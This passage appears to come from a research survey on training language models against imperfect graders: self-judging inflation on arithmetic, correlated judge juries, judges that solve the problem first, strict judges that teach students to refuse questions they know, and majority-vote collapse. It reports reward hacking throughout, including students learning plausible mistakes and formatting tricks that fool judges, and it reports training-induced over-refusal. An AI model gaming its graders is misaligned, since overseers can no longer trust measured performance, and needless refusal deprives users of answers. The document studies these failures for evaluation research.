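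One faulty grader did not penalise unnecessary features. The student learned to list nearly everything, and its true reward fell to 0.667 and 0.639 in two runs. A second grader used an outdated copy of the rules. Its scores were often too low, but it still ranked answers almost correctly, and the students did about as well as with the perfect grader (0.875 and 0.840). A third misread each feature at random 15% of the time, and its students ended at 0.678 and 0.648, nearly as low as with the first grader. This noise was heavy, affecting about 80% of answers, but the result shows that random errors can also leave a student worse than when it started.

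Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the work with different software and added Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another family. The grader that ignored superfluous features reduced the true reward in all ten runs, and by a clear margin in seven. But the losses were smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. None of the explanations they tested accounts for the difference, so the direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size.

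Error rates still matter. In the arithmetic experiment, how often the "python" rule fired determined whether the student collapsed or learned almost normally. Gupta and Joshi also cite a comparison in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left a student worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

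## A model trained on its own verdicts in arithmetic

Most of the graders in the previous section had a planted flaw, or used an answer key or a set of tests. A judge with no planted flaw and no key can also reward wrong answers, which is particularly hard to notice when the student is its own judge. Zhou (2026) tested a self-judging model on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. Each answer is a single number, so a program could check the judge's verdicts exactly.

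### The training loop and the hidden audit

The main student was Qwen3-4B. It answered with its long reasoning switched off, giving only a final answer and a short outline of its steps. Training ran in two rounds, and each round had four steps:

1. The student wrote four answers to each of 128 problems.
2. The same model scored every answer from 0 to 1 without a reference. A score of at least 0.5 counted as acceptance.
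3. A program paired an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same problem.
4. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs instead of scores, made the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

The judge had instructions to grade strictly and solve each problem independently. A hidden audit checked the student's answers on 1,319 separate problems against the answer key.

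Over three runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose from an average of 72% to 94%, while the student's accuracy stayed near 20%. Without the audit, the student would have appeared to improve from fairly good to almost perfect.

A control run chose which answers to reinforce by checking them against the answer key. Acceptance did not inflate and accuracy rose by 3 points, so the inflation came from training against the judge, not from DPO itself. But even perfect verdicts produced only a small gain, which shows how little the model could learn from this training method. Though the experiment is good evidence about inflation, it is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can ever learn from its own grades.

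The student had learned to make mistakes that look right to language models in general, not just to its own judge. Zhou checked this by having other models regrade the answers. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of the wrong answers the student gave before training and 57% of those it gave afterwards, while Gemma-3-12B's acceptance rate rose from 76% to 92%. Qwen3-14B, which is more than three times the student's size, accepted 77% of the trained student's wrong answers.

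### How far acceptance can exceed accuracy

If *a* is the student's accuracy, the acceptance rate is

$$P = a(1 - \mathrm{FNR}) + (1 - a)\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap that the audit measures:

$$P - a = (1 - a)\,\mathrm{FPR} - a\,\mathrm{FNR}$$

False acceptances widen the gap and false rejections narrow it, so the gap reaches its maximum, 1 − *a*, when the judge accepts every answer. For Zhou's student, that maximum was about 80 points. The gap rose from 52 points before training to 74 afterwards, so the judge ended up accepting at least 92% of the wrong answers. J fell to 0.06.

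As with the judge of video answers earlier, a small gap between measured and true accuracy can hide large errors that cancel out. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), a study of questions about solar-cell materials, one judge's verdicts gave an overall accuracy of 20.8%, almost the same as the true 20.4%. But the judge rejected 33.2% of the right answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones, which were far more common.

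The ceiling explains why a capable student is less exposed: it gives the judge fewer wrong answers to accept. Qwen3-4B solves about 93% of the GSM8K problems when it is free to reason. At that accuracy, even a judge that accepted everything could overstate the result by only 7 points. Zhou also repeated the main experiment with four sizes of Qwen3, using 128 of the audit problems:

| Student and judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Acceptance after | Gap after | Ceiling after |
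|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.0% | 15.9% | 79.4% | 63.5 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.5% | 29.9% | 90.9% | 60.9 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.0% | 33.1% | 95.1% | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.2% | 39.1% | 92.2% | 53.1 | 60.9 |

The largest model had the smallest gap because it made fewer mistakes, not because it judged better. Its gap was 87% of the ceiling, compared with 76% for the smallest model.

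The outcome depends on the student's ability relative to the task, so reasoning does not protect a student whose problems are hard enough. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write programs for 120 recent programming problems with full reasoning. About 70% of the valid programs failed the hidden tests, and when the model judged its own programs, it accepted 44.5% of those failures. Zhou found the same weakness in judging on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, so it is not limited to arithmetic.

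### Why a jury shares the error

One precaution is to require several judges from different model families to agree. If three judges each accept half of the wrong answers and their errors are independent, all three will accept only 12.5% of the wrong answers. But if all three tend to accept answers that look plausible, their errors will overlap and more wrong answers will get through.

Let *s* be the plausibility of a wrong answer and *q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*) the chance that judge *i* accepts it. Suppose that every judge is more likely to accept more plausible answers, and that nothing else links their verdicts. Then

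$$\mathbb{E}[q_1(s)\,q_2(s)\,q_3(s)] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[q_1(s)]\;\mathbb{E}[q_2(s)]\;\mathbb{E}[q_3(s)]$$

where the averages are over all the wrong answers. The left side is the share that a unanimous jury accepts, and the right side is the share it would accept if the errors were independent. For example, suppose that half of the wrong answers look plausible, and that each judge accepts 90% of those and 10% of the others. Each judge accepts 50% overall, but the jury accepts 36.5%, nearly three times the independent figure. If the student then learns to make only plausible mistakes, the jury accepts 73%.

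Other voting rules have the same problem. Once answers are plausible enough to convince every judge, any rule that accepts a unanimous vote must accept them. This argument depends on every judge responding to plausibility, so it would not apply to a panel with a judge that checks answers in some other way.

Zhou tested a jury of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that accepted an answer only when all three approved it. In one run, the jury accepted 55% of the trained student's wrong answers, compared with the 47% expected if the judges' errors were independent. The strictest judge alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two lowered the rate by only two percentage points. The jury's average over three runs was higher, at 65%.

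Using the jury's verdict as the training reward left accuracy unchanged but raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The jury's J fell from 0.36 to 0.06. Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to accepting 85%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a jury contains. Nine judges from seven model families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 people served as ground truth. If *k* judges have an average correlation *φ* between their errors, the effective number of independent votes is

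$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The jury's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two other datasets, the best member was more accurate than the jury by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

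Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, and Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the judges' errors may be reasonable minority readings. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better figure, 3.5 effective votes from ten judges, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It also suggests that using different models helps a little, since their errors had an average correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 for two Qwen judges that differed only in their training seed. Neither paper trained a student against the jury, so both estimates come from answers that nobody had optimized to score well with it.

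### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the student's, and accept the student's answer only if the two match. This remedy requires no answer key, and the student's answer can stay in the prompt.

On the 128-problem audit, a judge that Zhou told to recompute the solution and reject when uncertain still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When the same model had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%, or about one answer in this small sample. The same change raised a Llama-3.1-8B judge's J from 0.08 to 0.91. Apparently the judges could already solve these problems. Zhou attributes the errors to anchoring, in which a judge that starts from the student's answer assesses whether it seems reasonable instead of working out the correct answer.

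In a stricter version, the judge solves the problem without seeing the student's answer at all. This version obeys a simple bound. If a problem has only one right answer, and the judge's answer matches a wrong one from the student, the judge must be wrong as well. So if *v* is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the student got wrong,

$$\mathrm{FPR} \leq 1 - v$$

Zhou puts this ceiling at 7% for Qwen3-4B. On the full set of test problems, the judge accepted only about 1% of the wrong answers, because two models that both fail seldom arrive at the same wrong number. It accepted 97% of the right answers, for a J of 0.96. The bound also reveals what went wrong with the instruction to recompute. A judge that accepts 71.9% of wrong answers when independent solving allows at most 7% cannot have been solving the problems independently. (A judge that commits first but can see the student's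 answer has no such guarantee, since the answer could still influence what it writes.)

The stricter version also worked as a training reward. Over three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while the ordinary judge's false positive rate rose from 65% to 89% on the same problems. Zhou repeated the comparison with Gemma-3-12B as the student. When Gemma judged itself, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs with no change in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two. When the judge was Qwen3-4B, which solved the problems itself, there was no inflation in any of three runs, but the student's accuracy still stayed roughly flat.

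### Where the remedy stops working

The bound is weak when the judge cannot solve the problem. A judge that solves half the problems the student gets wrong could accept up to half the wrong answers, and would accept that many if it made the same mistakes as the student.

The remedy failed in this way in Zhou's programming tests. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a judge picked the one it rated highest. No training took place, but selecting programs this way also optimizes against the judge. When Qwen3-1.7B was also the judge, it accepted the chosen programs at a rate 58.8 points above their true pass rate. Having it write its own solution first raised the gap to 63.7 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. The same change reduced Qwen3-8B's gap from 37.8 to 22.7 points, and a 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than that. A judge also can't check a program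 just by seeing whether it matches its own solution, as it can with a number.

Hard problems also cause false rejections. Gupta and Joshi cite a reference-free judge that rejected 49.0% of right answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest.

The setup of the arithmetic experiment somewhat favours the remedy. The student answers without reasoning and gets 20% right, while the judge has the same weights but can reason and gets 93% right, so in effect a much stronger model is grading a weaker one. In the Gemma comparison, the solving judge had reasoning on and could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could write only 256, so some of the improvement may come from more reasoning and not from the order of the steps.

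There is also a practical objection. A judge that solves 93% of the problems is in effect an answer key with 7% of its entries wrong, and a developer could use its answers as references directly. The remedy is then a cheap way of making a key, which is useful, but it does not help with problems that no available model can solve. (In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), the answer that most of the student's own samples agree on serves as the key, an approach that the next section discusses.)

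Zhou's student models had at most 14 billion parameters and trained for two short rounds. Such a severe handicap on reasoning is also unusual in current training, so we can't assume that a capable reasoning model would show the same rise from 72% to 94% on school arithmetic. The closest practical equivalent is probably a strong model training on problems that it usually gets wrong and that its judge can't solve either.

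### Larger judges and larger students

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested whether the inflation survives when students write out worked solutions and a separate judge grades them. The students were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They trained with GRPO on 5,473 GSM8K problems, and their reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct. The judge had no reference and did not change during training. This table shows the results on 200 separate problems with three of the judges, all from the Qwen2.5 family:

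| Judge | Student | Accuracy before | Accuracy at step 150 | Acceptance before | Acceptance at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% | 9% | 68% | 100% |
| 3B | 0.5B | 33% | 25% | 57% | 91% |
| 7B | 0.5B | 33% | 33% | 47% | 58% |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 61% | 43% | 78% | 99% |
| 3B | 1.5B | 61% | 59% | 69% | 90% |
| 7B | 1.5B | 61% | 61% | 66% | 78% |

Across twelve combinations of judge and student, average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points during training. The share of answers the judge accepted rose in all eleven combinations for which Wang recorded it. Weak judges substantially lowered accuracy. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 judge, the smaller student's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

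These results qualify Zhou's ceiling. The larger student had a smaller gap under each of the three judges, which is consistent with the ceiling. But the ceiling rises when accuracy falls. The 0.5B student started with a ceiling of 67 points and ended with a gap of 91 under the weakest judge in the table. A capable student is therefore safer at the start of training, but it stays safer only if training does not reduce its accuracy.

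When the answer key supplied the reward, the larger student gained 5.4 points, so its failure to improve under the judges was due to their feedback. The smaller student gained 2.2 points, which could be chance. The judges' feedback can explain why the smaller student's score fell, but that student might not have improved even with correct feedback.

Wang also examined whether a judge is protected by its lead over the student or by its own skill. The 3B judge had a slightly larger lead in size, at about six times its 0.5B student, compared with about five times for the 7B judge and its 1.5B student. Yet the 3B judge's student fooled it to the same degree 3.5 times sooner. This favours the judge's own skill as the explanation, although twelve combinations are too few to separate the two formally. Size is also an unreliable measure of skill. Late in training with the 0.5B student, the 7B Qwen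 judge accepted 47% of wrong answers, an 8B Llama judge 76% and a 7B OLMo judge 89%.

The accepted mistakes were ordinary. In one problem, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The student worked out all three numbers correctly but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the answer.

Even with an answer key, accuracy on the training answers would have been misleading. Under the 7B judge, the smaller student's accuracy on those answers rose from 23% to a peak of 47%, but it did no better on the separate problems when it gave its single most likely answer. Training answers are sampled randomly, and they had mostly become more like the answer the student already favoured. An audit should therefore also test the student on separate problems without random sampling.

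Even a much stronger judge can fail suddenly. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a Qwen3-4B student trained to answer questions using rewards from GPT-4o. Around step 400, its judged accuracy on a separate set of factual questions jumped from about 5% to 95%, but only 6.7% of the answers judged correct contained the reference answer. The student had learned to write answers with headings, bullet points, bold type and the phrase "Key context:". Three other models and every other mix of rewards behaved normally, so this was one unlucky run.

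*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports an encouraging case in which the judge's reward is its estimate of the probability that an answer is right. If the judge is calibrated, about 70% of the answers it scores at 0.7 are right, and the average reward equals the student's accuracy. The researchers checked 25,600 answers per run from a Qwen3-1.7B student against an answer key that the judge never saw, and the average reward never exceeded true accuracy. But the uncalibrated judge in the same comparison undervalued right answers even more, so the experiment does not show that calibration helps once a student has learned to exploit its judge.

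### Judges of retrieval systems

Developers also use judges to choose between retrieval systems, which look up documents before answering. In the comparison on solar-cell materials, Qwen3-14B ranked such systems under three conditions. Its ranking correlated with the true one at 0.73 when it saw reference answers, 0.33 when it saw only the retrieved passages, and 0.07 when it saw only the question and answer. In the last condition, it ranked a model with no documents first. That model was right 4.2% of the time, and the judge accepted 67.9% of its errors. Because so few of the model's answers were right, a judge that responds to plausibility could overrate it by almost 96 points, more than it could overrate any system with better answers.

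Acting on such verdicts can make a system worse even without training. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a system revise its answers using a judge's feedback. When the judge did not have access to the material that the answers had to adhere to, the system ended up performing worse than it started on both question answering and instruction following. The judge's access to information mattered more than the choice of judge, across three judges whose prices differed at least tenfold.

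However, access to evidence is not enough to make a checker useful for training. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, trained a medical retrieval system with GRPO, using four different checkers to decide whether the evidence supported its claims. Whether the system could learn from a checker depended on the distribution of the checker's verdicts during training, not on its accuracy on a fixed test, because GRPO needs verdicts that differ within a group.

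## A strict judge and the capitals of former states

Yue and Vance found that a strict judge, which accepts only answers it rates as almost certainly correct, can make a student stop answering questions it knows. Stricter judging is a natural remedy for the earlier cases, where judges did most of their harm by accepting wrong answers. Yue and Vance were investigating more broadly what a student carries over from its grader to questions it never trained on.

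### A task that rewards "I don't know"

The students answered short factual questions from memory or replied "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the chance of acceptance was above one half.

This option makes false rejections more harmful. In the tasks described earlier, a student learned nothing from a question if the checker rejected every answer. Here, if the checker rejects every answer but one reply in the group is "I don't know", that reply gets a higher reward than the rejected answers, and training makes it more likely.

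The students were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each trained with GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions from one of three collections (PopQA, TriviaQA or NQ-open), and saw each question about five times. A penalty kept it close to the untrained model. About 750 other questions served as the test. The 814 runs differed mainly in the grader:

- an answer key that compared strings
- five reference-free judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters
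- Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger reference-free judge
- a 9-billion-parameter Qwen judge that saw the reference
- the student's own majority vote
- artificial graders whose errors the researchers placed by hand

True reward is the training reward recomputed with ground truth, on a scale from 0 to 100. An answer counted as right if it matched the key or if Sonnet judged it right when shown the reference. Human annotators agreed with Sonnet's verdicts on 93% of a sample.

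### How a judge becomes strict

Each reference-free judge gave a probability that an answer was correct, and accepted the answer if this exceeded a threshold. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the Qwen judge accepted 80% of Llama's PopQA answers, including half of the wrong ones, and its student almost never said "I don't know". Telling the judge to accept only answers it was certain of barely changed this. Even when the reward for "I don't know" was raised to 0.85, the Qwen student gave twice as many wrong answers under the lenient Qwen judge as it did with the answer key.

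Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted a chosen share of the untrained student's answers. The "key-matched" setting accepts as many answers as the answer key does. These are the Qwen judge's error rates on Llama's PopQA answers:

| Setting | Threshold | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.500 | 13% | 49% | 0.38 |
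| Key-matched | 0.798 | 26% | 18% | 0.56 |
| Accepts about 50% | 0.940 | 42% | 6% | 0.52 |
| Accepts about 35% | 0.982 | 56% | 2% | 0.42 |

J is similar for the most lenient and the strictest judge, although they make opposite mistakes. The strictest judge accepts only 37% of Llama's answers, although about 83% are right. At that acceptance rate, it has to reject at least 1 − 0.37/0.83, or 55%, of the right answers, even if every answer it accepts is right. The acceptance rate does not determine which right answers it rejects.

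### Verdicts on single answers

A student memorises the wrong answers that a lenient judge accepts, but this mostly doesn't carry over to new questions. On training questions, judges accepted their own students' wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, compared with 3 points on new questions.

An artificial grader gave the same result. It used an arbitrary formula to accept a fixed 35% of possible wrong answers. After its students were trained, it accepted 83% to 85% of their wrong answers to training questions, but only 35% to 36% on new questions, the rate expected by chance. These false acceptances resemble the gaps in unit tests described earlier, because exploiting one doesn't help on the next question.

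Correct verdicts could have been more useful if they had taught a student which of its answers to trust. To test this, Yue and Vance compared each trained student with a simple rule applied to the untrained one. The untrained student answers every new question 32 times, and the rule counts how many of these samples agree with the student's usual answer. If the trained student says "I don't know" to 40% of the questions, the rule does the same for the 40% with the least agreement and gives the usual answer to the rest. Because both abstain equally often, a higher true reward for the trained student would mean that it had better chosen when to abstain or had learned new answers.

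On average, students trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the rule. Students trained with Sonnet as the judge scored 0.3 points above it, and those trained with the judge that had the reference scored 1.0 above, but neither difference was statistically significant. Much higher scores were possible. On PopQA, Llama earned 83.7 points after training with the key, but it would have earned 89.9 if it had answered every question it could get right and no others.

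Per 100 new questions, students trained with the key corrected 1.5 wrong answers and spoiled 1.3 right ones. Some of this change would happen with any grader, since students trained on their own votes, which contain no outside knowledge, corrected 0.8 answers and spoiled 1.1. Compared with those students, the net gain in correct answers per 100 questions was 0.4 for students trained with the key, 0.8 with Sonnet and 1.2 with the judge that had the reference, so a grader's knowledge added about one correct answer per 100.

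This is perhaps unsurprising for trivia, where knowing one fact seldom helps with another. The students mainly learned to use their own uncertainty without drawing 32 samples. The form of an answer also carried over. Under the OLMo judge, Llama began to answer NQ-open questions in full sentences, and it got right about a third of the questions it used to get wrong, compared with 12% under the key.

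The result also depends on the penalty for drifting from the untrained model. Without this penalty, between 22% and 94% of the answers to new questions changed, and accuracy fell from 75% to 39% in two Llama runs with a lenient judge.

### Eleven rejected capitals

Of the 750 PopQA training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly before training, and the Qwen judge at its strictest setting rejected 11 of those 12 answers. The judge could reject an answer even when it rated that answer as likely to be correct. For example, it gave "Rome", as the capital of the Roman Republic, a 0.96 probability of being correct, just below the threshold.

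Yue and Vance then listed 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in the training questions. Before training, the Llama model could name the capitals of 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones. After training, it refused to answer 98% of the questions about those 187 former states and 1% of the questions about present-day ones. It had named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire in all 32 samples before training, but answered "I don't know" in all six runs afterwards.

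Three other judges at the same strictness produced similar losses. Llama students refused 89% to 94% of the questions about former-state capitals that they had previously answered correctly, and Qwen students refused 53% to 82%. Strictness alone explains part of this loss. When the researchers added random false rejections to the answer key until students abstained equally often, Llama students refused 50% of these questions and Qwen students refused 19%.

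### Changing twelve verdicts

The judge rejected many training answers besides the 12 about former states, so the comparison with random rejections does not prove that those 12 caused the loss. To isolate their effect, Yue and Vance built two versions of a grader that copied the Qwen judge's rejections at the more lenient key-matched setting. The versions differed only in that one accepted all 12 former-state answers and the other rejected them all. Yue and Vance trained Llama three times with each version.

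Llama refused 5% of the unseen former-state capitals it had known when the 12 answers were accepted, and 90% when they were rejected. The highest rate in any run was 13% with the answers accepted, and the lowest was 79% with them rejected, so the effect is much larger than the variation between runs.

A similar experiment at the strictest setting, based on the Mistral judge, changed the number of rejections gradually. Llama refused 31% of the capitals when the grader rejected none of the 12 answers, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all of them. The first figure is uncertain because it averages two runs, at 9% and 54%.

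The trained students could still give the right answer for most of the capitals questions they had refused. Yue and Vance forced them to answer by blocking the words "I don't know" as they generated replies. The Llama student trained with the strict Qwen judge then gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused. Across four strict judges, the figures were 95% for the Llama student and 90% for the Qwen student.

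Students also distinguished between former and present-day states more sharply than their judges did. When Llama named a capital correctly, the strict OLMo judge rejected the answer 84% of the time for former states and 46% of the time for present-day ones. After training with this judge, Llama refused 89% of the former-state capitals it had known but only 5% of the present-day ones. The reward scheme may explain this. If the student recognises the kind of question but cannot predict which answers the judge will reject, the average reward for a right answer is 0.16 for former states and 0.54 for present-day ones, compared with 0.5 for "I don't know". The student then maximises its reward by refusing every former-state question and answering every present-day one. This cannot be the whole explanation, because four rejections out of 12 were enough to make Llama refuse most former-state capitals.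 A rule based on expected reward also failed to predict the differences between judges.

### Why the overall scores looked normal

The next table shows how Llama did on PopQA after training with various graders. Before training, its true reward was 80.7.

| Grader | Wrong answers | "I don't know" | True reward | Known former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 11% | 10% | 83.7 | 2% |
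| Qwen judge, default | 18% | 1% | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, key-matched | 6% | 26% | 81.0 | 42% |
| Qwen judge, accepts about 35% | 0.4% | 61% | 69.0 | 98% |
| Five-judge jury, accepts about 35% | under 1% | 65% | 67.6 | 95% |
| Sonnet | 12% | 7% | 84.2 | 0% |
| Qwen judge with the reference | 9% | 11% | 85.9 | 0% |
| Student's own vote | 7% | 20% | 82.9 | 11% |

The key-matched judge looks like a good compromise. Compared with the default setting, it cut wrong answers by two thirds for a loss of 0.7 points of true reward. A developer who saw only the middle columns would not know that the student had stopped naming 42% of the former-state capitals it knew. (Individual runs ranged from 10% to 68%, so the average is rather uncertain.)

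The loss does not show up in the overall results because former states are a small part of the test. Llama knew only 11 of their capitals among the 750 ordinary test questions, so refusing all 11 would raise its abstention rate by at most 1.5 points. Strict judges also allowed more answers elsewhere, which offset the extra refusals. Across all three datasets, their students refused 25.5 known answers per 100 questions, compared with 26.6 for students trained with equally strict random rejections. In the experiment that changed 12 verdicts, the students that lost the category abstained slightly less than the others, on 6% of test questions compared with 8%.

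Yue and Vance recommend checking for such losses before training. A developer can have the judge grade the answers that the untrained student gives consistently, and count the rejections for each kind of question. For Llama, kinds with more rejections tended to have more refusals later at the two strictest settings (rank correlations of 0.65 and 0.50), but not at the key-matched one (0.14). The check also depends on how the developer groups the questions. Capitals as a whole had the lowest rejection rate of ten kinds, because most of those training questions were about familiar countries.

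### A reference, a jury and a better key

Showing the Qwen judge the reference prevented the loss at its default threshold and gave the highest true reward in the table. But even with the reference, when the researchers raised this judge's threshold until it accepted only 35% of answers, Llama again refused far more former-state capitals than present-day ones. Much of that gap also appeared with random rejections, so the judge's choice of which answers to reject mattered less than it did without a reference.

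The jury accepted an answer if at least three of its five judges did. It separated right answers from wrong ones better than its members did, but at the strict setting it still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, depending on the student. After training with this jury, Llama refused 95% of the known former-state capitals and Qwen refused 85%. Voting does not remove these errors because the judges share them, as judges on a jury often do. When one judge rejected a right PopQA answer, at least two of three other judges also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A more lenient jury rejected only two to four of the 12 answers and might do better, but nobody trained a student with it.

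Even an answer key can cause this kind of harm. On NQ-open, the key's string matching rejected 37% to 39% of right answers, across all kinds of questions, and the students came to refuse questions generally. Llama abstained on 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs ended up answering "I don't know" to everything. Those four students had also lost knowledge, as they were right 4% of the time when forced to answer, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

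### A second category, and where the effect may stop

The pattern with former states could have been a coincidence, since Yue and Vance built their list after noticing the judge's rejections, so they looked for another category. Strict judges had rejected 62% of Llama's confident, correct training answers to questions like "In what country is X?", and five test examples suggested that its students refused such questions.

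The researchers then tried 2,569 new PopQA questions, including 85 country questions that Llama had answered correctly and consistently before training. Students of the strict judges refused 83% of these on average, compared with 42% for students trained with equally strict random rejections and 3% for those trained with the key. For Qwen the figures were 52%, 27% and 4%. The effect was much weaker at the less strict settings and disappeared at the key-matched one.

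On questions about genre and occupation, strict judges caused fewer refusals than random rejections did. Students gave up on the capitals of many little-known present-day places as well as those of former states. They seem to have learned a category something like "the capital of anything that is not a familiar country".

Both categories come from PopQA, where 142 of the 750 training questions asked for a capital, so the students had an unusually good chance to learn a rule about capitals. Three smaller students showed the effect more weakly. Yue and Vance also looked for it in open-ended requests that a model could refuse, but the judges' false rejections were not concentrated in particular categories, so they did not train a student on those requests. The experiments are strong evidence about short factual answers, but they do not show whether the same pattern would appear in essays or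 advice.

### A key made from the student's own votes

If a grader's knowledge adds so little on new questions, a student may not need a knowledgeable grader to learn when to abstain. Yue and Vance tested this by making an answer key from the untrained student's samples and keeping it fixed during training. If at least 20 of the student's 32 answers to a training question agreed, the key used the shared answer. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward.

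Across six combinations of student and dataset, this method scored 0.2 points below the real answer key on average, with a 95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. None of its 18 runs collapsed into constant refusal. The Qwen students refused to name 9% of the former-state capitals they had known, and the Llama students refused to name 11%.

The near-tie somewhat overstates how well the vote did, because it includes NQ-open, where the real key was poor. On the other two datasets, the vote improved on the untrained student by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 4.3 for the key. Sonnet and the judge with the reference also did better than the vote, by 2.0 and 3.1 points on the combinations they covered.

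Most of the shortfall came from Qwen on TriviaQA, where the vote was 3.4 points behind because the student was overconfident. Its answers were right half the time only when 29 of 32 samples agreed, so a cut of 20 rewarded many that were probably wrong. Two runs with a cut of 27 matched the key. But finding the right cut takes labelled questions, and even 100 of them gave only a rough estimate. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar but more general point that, without outside supervision, it is usually impossible to tell when a model's majority answer is wrong.

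### Wrong labels that give mostly right rewards

Other researchers have used majority votes to train reasoning, usually with a new vote at every step. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each competition problem 64 times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. Training on the 2024 AIME problems, without the correct answers, raised its accuracy on them from 12.9% to 40.2%.

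At the start, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them did not match the wrong majority answer, so they correctly received no reward. On average, the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the samples.

However, most of the rewards on a question can be right without the feedback being useful. Suppose a student gives the right answer 10% of the time, one particular wrong answer 17% of the time and various other wrong answers the remaining 73%. The vote selects the common wrong answer, so 73% of the rewards are right, but J is about −0.19. It is negative for the same reason as with the answer keys that listed a student's own common mistakes.

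Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why training can succeed anyway. A training step combines many questions into one change to the model, and a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answers. Wrong labels therefore matter mainly if their effects add up. Let *B* be the number of questions in a step, *ε* the share with a wrong label, *ρ*<sub>e</sub> the average alignment between the errors these labels cause, and *ρ*<sub>g</sub> the average alignment between the contributions of correct labels. If errors and correct contributions are equally large on average, the misdirected part of the step, relative to the correct step, has size *R*, where

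$$R^2 = \varepsilon \, \frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B - 1)\rho_g}$$

The researchers measured a *ρ*<sub>g</sub> of 0.022 in one model. With that value and 256 questions, 30% of them wrongly labeled, *R* is about 0.21 if the errors are unrelated (*ρ*<sub>e</sub> = 0), and it falls to 0.07 with ten times as many questions. If the errors are as aligned as the correct contributions, *R* is 0.35 and falls only to 0.31 with the same increase.

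In five models, the errors from majority votes were about as unrelated as those from random rewards. Reversing a random 30% of correct rewards also preserved the direction of training, but reversing the same share by a rule based on answer length destroyed it. This may also explain what Yue and Vance observed, since a dozen false rejections of the same kind push the student in the same direction, while false acceptances on unrelated questions push it in unrelated directions.

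### When the vote collapses

The match between votes and correct labels holds for single steps, but Wilson and colleagues found that training with correct labels still gave better final results. Longer runs can do much worse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on about 17,400 mathematics problems. With majority votes, accuracy on separate tests at first rose as fast as with correct labels. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then fell sharply while the training reward jumped. The model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem.

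That strategy gets the maximum reward because the reward measures only agreement. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that answered 0 to science questions after 846 steps. On one question, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams but then gave 0 as its final answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports the same behaviour in mathematics.

Careful settings seem to delay the collapse but not prevent it. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, combined the most stable settings they could find, and training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Gupta and Joshi cite a run from that paper in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the training reward kept rising.

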